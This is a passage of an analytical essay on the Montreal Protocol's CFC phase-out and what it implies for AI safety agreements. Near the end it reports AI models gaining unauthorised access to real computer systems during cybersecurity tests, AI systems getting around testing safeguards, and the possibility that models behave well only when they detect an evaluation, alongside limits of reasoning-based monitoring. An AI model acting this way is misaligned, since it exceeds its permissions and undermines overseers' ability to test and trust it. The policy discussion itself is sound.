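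Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty does not limit CFCs and related compounds that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Governments assumed that almost none would escape, and in 1990 they only urged one another to keep losses low. Reimann and colleagues (2026) project that, without new measures, emissions linked to feedstock will equal 3.6% of the amount produced through 2100, seven times the earlier estimate of 0.5%. That could delay the recovery of ozone at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the study. This is at least twice the longest delay the panel attributes to the illegal CFC-11.

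HFC-23 presents a similar problem for the climate. Reports of production and abatement implied that factories emitted 2,200 tonnes in 2019, but measurements of the air showed about 17,200. HFC-23 has a warming potential of 14,800, so the 15,000-tonne difference is equivalent to about 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Governments considered the discrepancy again in November 2026, when they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

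## Did the treaty cause the substitutes, and what did they cost?

World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the Montreal meeting, by Dugoua's calculation from UNEP data. Economists still disagree about how much of this decline the treaty caused. Some think substitutes were at hand and governments merely agreed to a cheap change, while others think the treaty forced companies to develop the substitutes.

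### Two readings of the Montreal agreement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the agreement suited American manufacturers, who "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives." That was true of spray cans but hardly true of refrigerators or insulation, since DuPont had revived its research only in 1986 and nobody was selling HFC-134a. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made a more careful argument in 1997. As Dugoua summarises it, they thought the United States and some other countries signed because the treaty would cost them little. They relied on a 1987 EPA analysis in which the benefits, mostly avoided cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry.

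Both arguments fit a theory that the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994. Each country pays for its own cuts in pollution, but every country benefits from them. Suppose that each of ten equal countries can make a cut worth 1 to every country, itself included. If the cut costs 0.8, each country will make it alone, and a treaty adds nothing. If it costs 4, all ten gain by acting together, because each pays 4 and receives 10. But if one country drops out while the other nine continue, it pays nothing and still receives 9, which is more than the net gain of 6 it would get by taking part. The others can make the same calculation, so the agreement collapses.

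Barrett concluded that many countries will stick to an agreement only when cutting pollution is cheap, and in that case most would have cut it anyway. He saw the Montreal Protocol as such a case. But in the example, the treaty would also survive if dropping out cost a country more than 3. The Protocol's trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed out, and Barrett himself suggested in 1999 that these restrictions had solved the enforcement problem.

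Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave the treaty much more credit, writing that it was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible." Dugoua points out that he supported this only with articles from the *New York Times* and *Chemical & Engineering News*. Benedick also remembered the agreement as uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve it. Britain, the main European opponent of controls, had just handed over the European Community's presidency, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the Community's negotiators. Diplomats tend to remember their negotiations as nearly failing, but if Benedick was right, the agreement depended more on political luck than on the state of research.

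The dispute is partly about what "cheap" means. A treaty can be worth its cost to a country because it prevents so many cancers, even if the substitutes are expensive and not fully tested. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence supports only this weaker claim, but other writers have turned it into the claim that substitutes already existed. Dugoua thinks governments and companies expected the Montreal cuts to be affordable, but companies still had to do the research to make them so.

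Barrett's theory also implies that countries would have made similar cuts without a treaty. Before 1987, they had restricted CFCs on their own only in spray cans, where switching cost little or even saved money. The United States might well have gone further without a treaty, since the EPA wanted deep cuts and DuPont expected strict domestic rules. Britain and France had shown no sign of doing so. The theory so far fits the American decision to sign better than the agreement as a whole.

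### Counting patents before and after 1987

Dugoua's study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, was the first statistical test of whether the treaty led to more research. The figures below come from her June 2023 working paper, dated three days before the journal accepted the article.

She chose 14 possible CFC substitutes, all HCFCs or HFCs. Twelve came from a December 1988 report on how the leading candidates would behave in the atmosphere, and two from histories of the treaty. She then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each compound (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the compounds. She dated each patent by its application date, since the patent office might take years to grant it.

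Few of the patents date from before 1987, and the number rose steeply afterwards. But patenting might have been rising throughout the chemical industry, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She used hazardous air pollutants, a group of chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law controls because they harm people's health. Many have industrial uses similar to those of the CFC substitutes, but they have nothing to do with the ozone layer. From this group she took the 28 compounds whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She could then estimate the treaty's effect as:

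effect = (change in patents per substitute) − (change in patents per comparison compound)

She also adjusted for differences in the patents' subjects and found about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992. This was an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4.

This method counts a patent once for each substitute it names, and nearly 40% of the patents named more than one. Dugoua's second method counts each patent once if it mentions any of the 14 compounds. It compares the total with an artificial control, a weighted mix of other pollutants that matches the substitutes' record before the treaty.

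| | Each compound counted separately | All 14 compounds counted together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | 21 per compound, or 294 in total | 84 in total |
| Increase in patents | Almost 400% | About 135% |
| Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 | 13 per compound, or 182 in total | 49 in total |
| Increase in articles | 576% | 177% |

The lower figures are safer to quote, but even they mean that patenting more than doubled. This is a normal response to a large expected rise in price. Economists predicted in 1983 that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000%. From this, Dugoua calculates that each 1% increase in the expected price led to 0.14 to 0.27% more patents. An earlier study of energy-saving inventions found increases of 0.06% in the short run and 0.35% in the long run for each 1% rise in energy prices.

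The monthly figures are also evidence against the suspicion that companies had finished substitutes and kept them secret. Once governments signed the treaty, a company with a hidden invention would have had every reason to patent it before a rival did, so applications would have jumped in the following months. Instead they rose gradually, and the effect became statistically significant only in 1989. DuPont and the American producer Allied probably had a head start on certain techniques, because within weeks of the signing they applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily. But most of the two companies' patents came after 1989.

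After 1987, 566 companies patented inventions involving the substitutes, and 87% of them had never done so before. Most of these newcomers filed few patents, while the other 13%, about 75 companies, filed 57% of the total. Patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30. Lubricant patents, rare or absent before the treaty, became an important category, which fits the trouble engineers had finding an oil for HFC-134a.

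Dugoua considered whether companies were responding to public anger over the ozone hole. She identified six substitutes used only in industry, for purposes consumers never saw, such as precision cleaning and large cooling machines. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too, so consumer pressure was probably not the main cause.

### What the patent count leaves out

Dugoua's estimate combines the effects of the treaty's signing, the ratifications of 1988, the London and Copenhagen changes, national laws such as the American Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, and new science. Comparing CFC substitutes with compounds such as benzene cannot separate the effect of the new science from the rest, because the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988 gave companies a reason to work on CFC substitutes but not on benzene.

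The science mattered a great deal to at least DuPont, which decided within days of the panel's report to stop making CFCs. Either the treaty or the report could have started the increase in research that becomes clear in 1989. Without the bad news of 1988, the Montreal limits would probably have prompted less research than Dugoua found, though it is impossible to say how much less.

The choice of compounds may also make the effect look larger than it was. Most were listed because experts considered them promising at the end of 1988, so some increase in patents on them was likely. This does not undermine the finding completely, because the industry already knew in 1980 which kinds of compound might work, and hardly anyone was patenting them then.

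A patent also doesn't show that a product is being made at scale. Companies made only 200 tonnes of HFC-134a in 1990, when they were already filing dozens of patents a year on it. Some patents aren't about making a substitute at all. The most cited one in Dugoua's collection describes an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a to deliver the drug salbutamol. To check whether minor mentions had inflated the count, she gave more weight to patents that named a compound often, and the effect remained.

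The study also misses some inventions. It counts a new way to clean circuit boards with water, or a refrigerator that runs on isobutane, only if the patent mentions an HCFC or HFC. These other alternatives eventually replaced far more CFCs than the 14 compounds did. Dugoua has good evidence that the treaty and what followed it produced a surge in research on new chemicals, but she did not measure how much those events contributed to the rest of the phase-out.

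### How a modest limit could lead to a ban

Dugoua reconciles her results with Barrett's theory by changing one assumption. Barrett and most later theorists treat the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. She argues that the cost falls as countries make cuts, because companies that have to change their methods learn to cut pollution more cheaply. Governments that start with a modest agreement may then be able to agree on more.

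Suppose countries emit 100 units of a pollutant. The first 50 units cost 1 each to eliminate and the other 50 cost 6 each. Governments consider the two halves separately and will pay up to 4 a unit. At first they agree to cut emissions by half, at a cost of 50. Whether they later eliminate the rest depends on how far research lowers the cost.

| Cost per unit of the second half | Most that governments will pay per unit | Outcome |
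| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (no progress) | 4 | They stop at half |
| 5 (some progress) | 4 | They stop at half |
| 3 (enough progress) | 4 | They eliminate the rest, for another 150 |
| 6 (no progress, but the damage turns out to be worse) | 7 | They eliminate the rest, for another 300 |

Research has to lower the cost by at least 2 for the ratchet to advance. If it lowers the cost to 3, the whole clean-up costs 200, compared with 350 if governments had required the full clean-up at the original prices. If the cost falls only to 5, the research has made some progress, but not enough for the ratchet to advance.

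The example doesn't explain why anyone would do research on the second half when the treaty requires only the first. Companies could make the Montreal cuts with methods they already knew, so they had little reason to build a plant for HFC-134a unless they expected governments to require deeper cuts. The treaty encouraged this expectation by scheduling regular reviews and allowing a majority to tighten the limits, and the science of 1988 made it much stronger. If everyone had believed the 50% cut was final, companies might have recycled more CFCs and invented very little.

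Between 1987 and 1990, cost forecasts for the new chemicals hardly changed, staying at two to five times the cost of CFCs. Confidence that the chemicals would work had grown, and forecasts of the damage from CFCs had become much worse. Governments probably agreed to a complete phase-out in London more because they had become willing to pay for it than because it had become cheaper.

Copenhagen is a better example of the ratchet, because by 1992 electronics companies were rapidly giving up CFC-113 and carmakers were selling cars with HFC-134a. But alarm about the ozone layer helped there too, and some of it was mistaken. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman, 1994), a critical study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, describes how the United States set its earlier deadline. In early 1992, scientists at a NASA press conference predicted severe ozone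 loss over North America that winter. The Senate voted unanimously to urge President Bush to move the phase-out to 1995, and he agreed. NASA admitted a few months later that the prediction had been wrong, but the government kept the new date.

New technology can also make it less tempting to leave an agreement. In the earlier example with ten countries, a country gained by dropping out because its cut cost 4. If it has built the new factories and the cut costs only 0.5 a year to maintain, it will keep making the cut whatever the others do. Dugoua cites a 2019 model by Harstad, Lancia and Russo in which countries invest more in clean technology than they otherwise would, to reduce their own temptation to leave.

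### Were the cost forecasts right?

The best study of whether the CFC phase-out cost less than predicted found mixed results, though people often cite the phase-out as proof that environmental rules turn out cheaper than experts predict. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared two forecasts of what it would cost the United States to limit CFCs with what happened to prices.

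American rules limited the supply of CFCs, so the price rose until some buyers gave them up. A foam maker that could switch to another gas for an extra $5 a kilogram would keep buying CFCs if their price had risen by $4, but would switch if it had risen by $6. The price increase therefore shows roughly what it cost the last buyers who switched, which economists call the marginal cost. It does not show the total cost, because many others had switched for less.

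The first forecast, made in May 1986 before the treaty, was much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main refrigerants and foam-blowing gases, but slightly too low for CFC-113. The second, made in August 1988 after the treaty, seems to have been too low for CFCs in general.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, explain the errors using an earlier draft of Hammitt's study. RAND, the research organisation that made the 1986 forecast, had not expected HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 in refrigeration, or two HCFCs to replace CFC-11 in important kinds of foam. By the time CFC-11 and CFC-12 cost $6 to $8 a kilogram, their consumption was 40 to 60% below the level forecasters had expected without controls. Users of CFC-113 depended less on new compounds, so RAND had less to foresee.

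The EPA's 1988 forecast went wrong partly because governments moved the deadlines, so users had to make cuts sooner than the EPA had assumed, before some of the cheaper technologies were available. The EPA had published an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, and the pessimistic one was fairly accurate for the cuts made in 1990 and 1991. Harrington and colleagues therefore class the forecast as accurate, which is more generous than Hammitt's own conclusion.

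They also give a reason to doubt that RAND's 1986 forecast proves experts exaggerate. Companies spent the next two years looking intensively for alternatives. If governments had imposed the limits immediately, the cost might have been close to what RAND predicted.

Harrington and colleagues reviewed 25 regulations, most of them American rules on pollution or safety at work. The total cost was lower than predicted for 12, higher for 2 and about right for 5, and they could not tell for the other 6. Eight of the rules, including the one on CFCs, relied on prices or tradable permits, and regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of them. But total costs were sometimes low because companies did not fully comply, which also reduced the benefits.

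*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) describes the earlier evidence for cost overestimates as "largely suggestive," because reviewers had used small, overlapping samples and often had only rough figures for actual costs. The paper examines 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the EPA had expected. DuPont similarly expected electronics companies to wait for a new solvent to replace CFC-113, but they complied in other ways. An early cost forecast for a technology-forcing rule is therefore likely to be wrong about the technology, and it could be too high or too low.

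Lieberman reports that the new refrigerant, HFC-134a, cost at least $7 a pound in 1994, or about $15.40 a kilogram. That was roughly nine to twelve times what CFCs had cost in 1987, or seven to nine times after adjusting for inflation. In 1987 the EPA's experts had estimated that it would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. Their estimate covered only production cost, without profit, but it was still a poor guide to what buyers would pay. The European chemical industry's estimate of eight to ten times, which had looked self-serving in 1986, was closer.

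Buyers could still afford the substitute, since a new car's air conditioner needed only about $15 worth. By 1994, limits and taxes had raised the wholesale price of CFC-12, the chemical it replaced, to between $8 and $10 a pound, so the substitute could be cheaper.

### A critic's bill for the United States

Lieberman calculated in his study that the phase-out would cost Americans $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion between 1994 and 2003 for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or roughly $445 to $994 per household. This was the highest cost estimate that opponents of the phase-out could cite.

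| Item | Estimated cost, 1994–2003 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle air conditioners | 28.0–42.0 |
| Extra energy use | 0–32.1 |
| HCFCs and HCFC equipment | 5.1–6.9 |
| Large cooling machines for buildings | 4.4–5.0 |
| Household refrigerators and freezers | 4.0–8.0 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 3.0–5.4 |
| **Total** | **44.5–99.4** |

Cars account for most of the lower total. Lieberman assumed that owners of 140 million vehicles would each have the air conditioner serviced twice more, and that each visit would cost $100 to $150 more than before the phase-out. But by his own figures, the price of a refill had risen by $60 to $80 since 1991, and the average repair by about $44. At those increases, the bill for cars would be $12 billion to $22 billion. His higher estimate depended on a reasonable guess that CFC-12 would become much more expensive after production ended.

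Some of what car owners paid was also a transfer within the country rather than a cost to it. When a mechanic passed the federal tax on CFC-12 on to a customer, the government could spend that money on something else. The extra profits of companies that had CFCs to sell were transfers too.

The energy figure is weaker still. Lieberman took a hypothetical estimate that replacing CFCs would increase electricity use by 13 to 94 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and used the middle of the range for his upper total. He acknowledged that recent government and industry studies had found little or no increase, but objected that the studies compared new equipment with old CFC equipment instead of the better CFC equipment engineers would have built by then. He was right in principle, but nobody could measure the efficiency of equipment that did not exist. Manufacturers had been reporting since 1991 that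 their best new designs were at least as efficient as the old ones.

Without the energy item, and with the car item based on price increases that had already occurred, the total falls to about $29–48 billion over ten years, or roughly $30 to $50 a year for each household. This is still a substantial sum, and Lieberman excluded some costs he could not estimate, such as equipment that might wear out sooner. He also counted no benefits and left out spray cans and electronics, where companies often saved money by switching.

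Lieberman also complained about haste. Manufacturers would normally have finished developing a new machine before selling it, but because of the deadline, he wrote, consumers were paying for "a multi-billion dollar field test of experimental equipment." At least ten new refrigerants had come into use within a few years. Some were incompatible with each other, so a mechanic who used the same gauges on two systems could contaminate one of them. Some mechanics expected to charge their customers about 25% more. Lieberman could not put a reliable figure on breakdowns and botched repairs, but they were still a cost of setting a deadline before the substitutes had been proven in use.

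### Comparing the uses

The next table compares the main uses of CFCs and halons. The last column shows how much of each use HCFCs and HFCs took over in developed countries. These figures come from *HFCs and PFCs* (Campbell, Shende and colleagues, 2005), a chapter of a report by the IPCC and the treaty's technology panel.

| Use | Substitutes in September 1987 | When users switched | Share replaced by HCFCs and HFCs |
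| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spray cans, except inhalers | Pumps and hydrocarbons on sale for over a decade | United States by 1979, Europe mostly by about 1990 | 3% |
| Solvents, mainly for electronics | Water cleaning and low-solids fluxes known but little used | Many large companies by 1994 | 3% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HCFC-22 on sale, HFC-134a only in laboratories | New cars from 1991, most new equipment by 1995 | 30% |
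| Insulating foam | No other gas insulated as well | New HCFCs from about 1993 | At most 45–50% |
| Fire protection | No equivalent chemical | Halon production ended in 1994, but aircraft still use old stocks | 20–25% |
| Inhalers | HFC-134a only in laboratories | Gradually, with exemptions until 2015 | Not given |

Across all uses of CFCs, HFCs replaced about 8% of what developed countries would otherwise have used, and HCFCs replaced about 12%. Other methods, including hydrocarbons, ammonia, water, recycling and wasting less, accounted for the remaining 80%. In 1989 the treaty's technology panel expected HCFCs and HFCs to take up to 40% of the market by 2000. The panel was forecasting for the whole world, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it seems to have overestimated how much the phase-out would depend on new chemicals.

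Emissions fell fastest where users could do without a new chemical. Between 1990 and 1995, emissions of CFC-113, a solvent, fell by 87%, from 215,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year, while emissions of CFC-12 fell by only 30%. These figures exaggerate the difference in how quickly users switched, because a solvent evaporates soon after a factory buys it, whereas a refrigerator may hold its CFC-12 for 20 years before leaking it.

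How ready a substitute was in 1987 explains only part of the pattern. HFC-134a was equally unready for cars and inhalers, yet it reached new cars in 1991 and still had not replaced every CFC inhaler more than twenty years later. Carmakers could decide for themselves that the gas worked well enough, but inhaler makers needed regulators' approval, as aircraft makers did to replace halon.

Users who switched later also had more substitutes to choose from. In developed countries, HCFCs and HFCs replaced up to half of the CFCs in insulating foam. When the Multilateral Fund paid to convert factories in developing countries, hydrocarbons replaced about two-thirds of the ozone-depleting substances in refrigerator insulation. By the time Campbell and colleagues wrote, the fund had also spent nearly $130 million on conversions to HFCs and about $250 million on conversions to HCFCs, and some of those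 factories would have to convert again.

The people who call the treaty cheap have a good case if we measure by volume, because most CFCs were replaced by something other than a new molecule, and many of those methods were known in 1987. A complete ban was harder, because replacing CFCs in refrigeration and insulating foam depended heavily on compounds that nobody was yet making at scale. Even the known methods, though, were not spreading fast enough to stop CFC production from growing.

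## AI agreements proposed or signed before safety methods are proven

In 1987, chemists already had formulas for the compounds that would replace CFCs in refrigerators and insulating foam. In late 2026, AI developers have many safety methods for making systems behave as intended or showing that they do, but they do not know which will still work on much more capable systems. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed AI agreements anyway, and have signed a few.

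### What safety methods can do in late 2026

Companies train their models to behave well, test them before release and monitor them in use. Training works most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned," but he was still very worried about future ones.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents but had not managed to train them away. It had turned off the models' safeguards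 against hacking for these tests, so the incidents are better evidence of what training had failed to teach the models than of how released products behave.

Tests of AI systems can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that small changes in how evaluators word a question can change the result significantly, and that nobody can anticipate every way a system might cause harm. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

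Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates how strong a safety argument developers can currently make. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its four reasons draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

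Four modest reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent, but these may share a weakness. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well in every generation's assessment. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities will appear suddenly as models get bigger.

AI models may be getting harder to monitor. The simplest way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

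The alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how a neural network works, but now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months. According to Smith, Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Useful monitors may therefore come sooner, but a complete explanation of a model's behaviour now looks further off.

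A UN scientific panel warned in July 2026 that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

### Four kinds of commitment

An AI agreement made before safety methods are proven has to settle what developers may do in the meantime and who has to prove what. There are four main options.

| Commitment | What developers may do in the meantime | Who has to prove what |
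| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban until safety is shown | Nothing above the limit | Developers, that a system is safe |
| Halt triggered by a warning sign | Continue until the warning | Evaluators, that a system is dangerous |
| Duty to test and report | Continue whatever the results | Nobody |
| Dated duty to reach a stated level of safety | Continue until the deadline | Developers, that they have reached the level in time |

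The ozone schedules were of the last kind because they limited the quantity of each group of chemicals and gave the date each limit took effect.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement among AI policy researchers over who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop its development, so he wants tests dramatic enough to persuade the public, such as a controlled trial of whether a model can help non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety." If a test is inconclusive, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

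### The MIRI draft: a ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement to prevent this. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later.

The draft limits the computation developers can use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Computation is only a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but it requires specialised chips that inspectors can count. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second,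 so one can calculate how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach each limit.

| Training computation | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance and accept monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |
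| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

Someone with a cluster that small would have to report any run longer than about a week, but would need months or years to reach the banned levels. The limits are strict by the industry's standards. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit for a new model, starting with GPT-4, released in 2023. The ban would stop companies from training anything like their current products, as well as the superintelligence that worries MIRI.

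MIRI's summary does not set a date for ending the ban or a test that a safety method would have to pass. MIRI hopes the ban would give researchers time to learn how to design superhuman systems safely. A technical body could adjust the limits, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions, and both would have to agree to fundamental changes. Members would review the agreement every three years. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure it would not have the means to build a superintelligence after leaving.

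*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same computing limits, which it describes as guesses, but different rules for changing them. A 15-member council would take most decisions by majority, so neither superpower would have a veto. By a two-thirds vote, the council could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or safety testing, if the agency's head considered them safe. The ban could therefore loosen gradually as methods improve, although the agency would still judge what counts as safe.

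The annotated draft would also give governments 120 days from the treaty's start to find all large clusters of AI chips and move them to declared facilities. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to unsupervised chips, much as countries outside the ozone treaty lost access to trade in CFCs. Under MIRI's version, members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build a superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks.

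MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips and opening secure channels between senior officials, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a halt if tests go badly

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. It would allow development to continue unless evaluators found a serious danger.

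1. Government AI safety institutes set a computing threshold and revise it as the technology changes.
2. Developers of models above the threshold let public evaluators examine them at intervals during development, with at least some access to their internal workings.
3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, member governments make sure that its development pauses.

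Developers would also have to undergo audits of their security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could not work without the United States and China.

They leave the threshold to the institutes, which is understandable because the limits they found in earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also don't define an unacceptable risk or say what would end a pause, though presumably the institutes would lift it once they were satisfied with the developer's changes.

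The proposal contains two different standards of proof. Governments must pause development if the institutes *determine* that a model poses an unacceptable risk, but Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes "should be convinced" that it does not. An evaluator who cannot tell either way would have to let the developer continue under the first standard and stop it under the second. Because the tests are immature, this would happen often, so negotiators would have to choose between the two standards.

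Scholefield and colleagues admit that people may react only to concrete evidence of harm. They therefore want governments to start by requiring companies to report incidents, which could build support for a treaty. By their reasoning, the incidents of 2026 should have made an agreement easier to reach.

### Promises to test and report

Governments did respond to such incidents, but mostly with calls for testing and information. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders asked for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.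 The leaders had not yet agreed on any rules.

The Paris Call of 9 November contains more specific promises. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta.

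The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to improve how they share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves them a lot of room to refuse.

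Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. This could be a step towards a halt triggered by a warning sign, but the declaration does not specify any warning sign that would oblige a company to use its shutdown mechanism.

The declaration's strongest wording commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards," but it leaves national authorities to establish or recognise those standards. It sets no minimum standard or deadline. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration was too weak. That seems fair, though a common way of reporting test results would at least make it easier to write a stricter agreement later.

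The United States and China, the two countries MIRI wants to sign first, have promised less. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles one of the early steps MIRI suggests. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

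US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Apart from the incident channel, these statements set out principles but impose no duties, and they do not fit any of the four kinds of commitment.

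At home, the US government has relied on companies to regulate themselves. In September, Trump brought together several technology executives to sign a self-regulation agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

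Guterres's deadline is for writing the rules, and developers would not have to make anything safer by then. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed "common baselines" for the most advanced systems and common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could turn a baseline into a safety requirement by giving it a measurable level and a deadline, but Guterres proposed neither for the baselines. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor would have to see the negotiations through.

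### The missing kind: a level of safety by a date

None of these agreements or proposals obliges developers to reach a stated level of safety by a stated date. The 120-day deadline in the annotated draft treaty is for moving chips. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let safety institutes require developers to show that risks are below a quantified level, as nuclear regulators do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal, for example, is that a reactor's core should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage each year. But Scholefield and colleagues don't propose an equivalent figure for AI or a date for meeting one.

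The closest example is a voluntary goal that Anthropic set for itself. In February 2026 the company was already paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it aimed to develop an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined. The goal covered only the filters that stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

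Anthropic had a technical approach in mind but only "moderate confidence" that it would work, because this was still a research problem. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounty programmes it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The company said on 6 October that it had met the goal, less than eight months after setting it and almost three months before the deadline.

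This is a small example of a technology-forcing commitment, since Anthropic chose the date before it had a proven method. But the company chose the target, judged its own success, and could have changed the goal if the research had gone badly. The goal was also narrow, because it measured how well Anthropic could find weaknesses in its filters, and a company can become very good at finding jailbreaks while its filters still let many through. A binding version would need a measure of how well the safeguards work, and someone other than the developer to check it.

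## Does the ozone case support early AI commitments?

Some people who want binding limits on AI cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason not to wait for better safety methods. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no commercially proven substitute.
2. A binding schedule brought substitutes into use.
3. Safety methods are to AI what substitutes were to CFCs.
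4. Therefore, governments can make binding commitments on AI before safety methods are mature.

When the Montreal Protocol was signed, substitutes were unproven for refrigeration, insulating foam, fire protection and inhalers, but not for spray cans. It is broadly true that the treaty led companies to develop and sell substitutes, though an article in Dialogue Earth rightly disputes that it led to their invention. Nobody has separated the treaty's effect from the effect of the alarming science of 1988.

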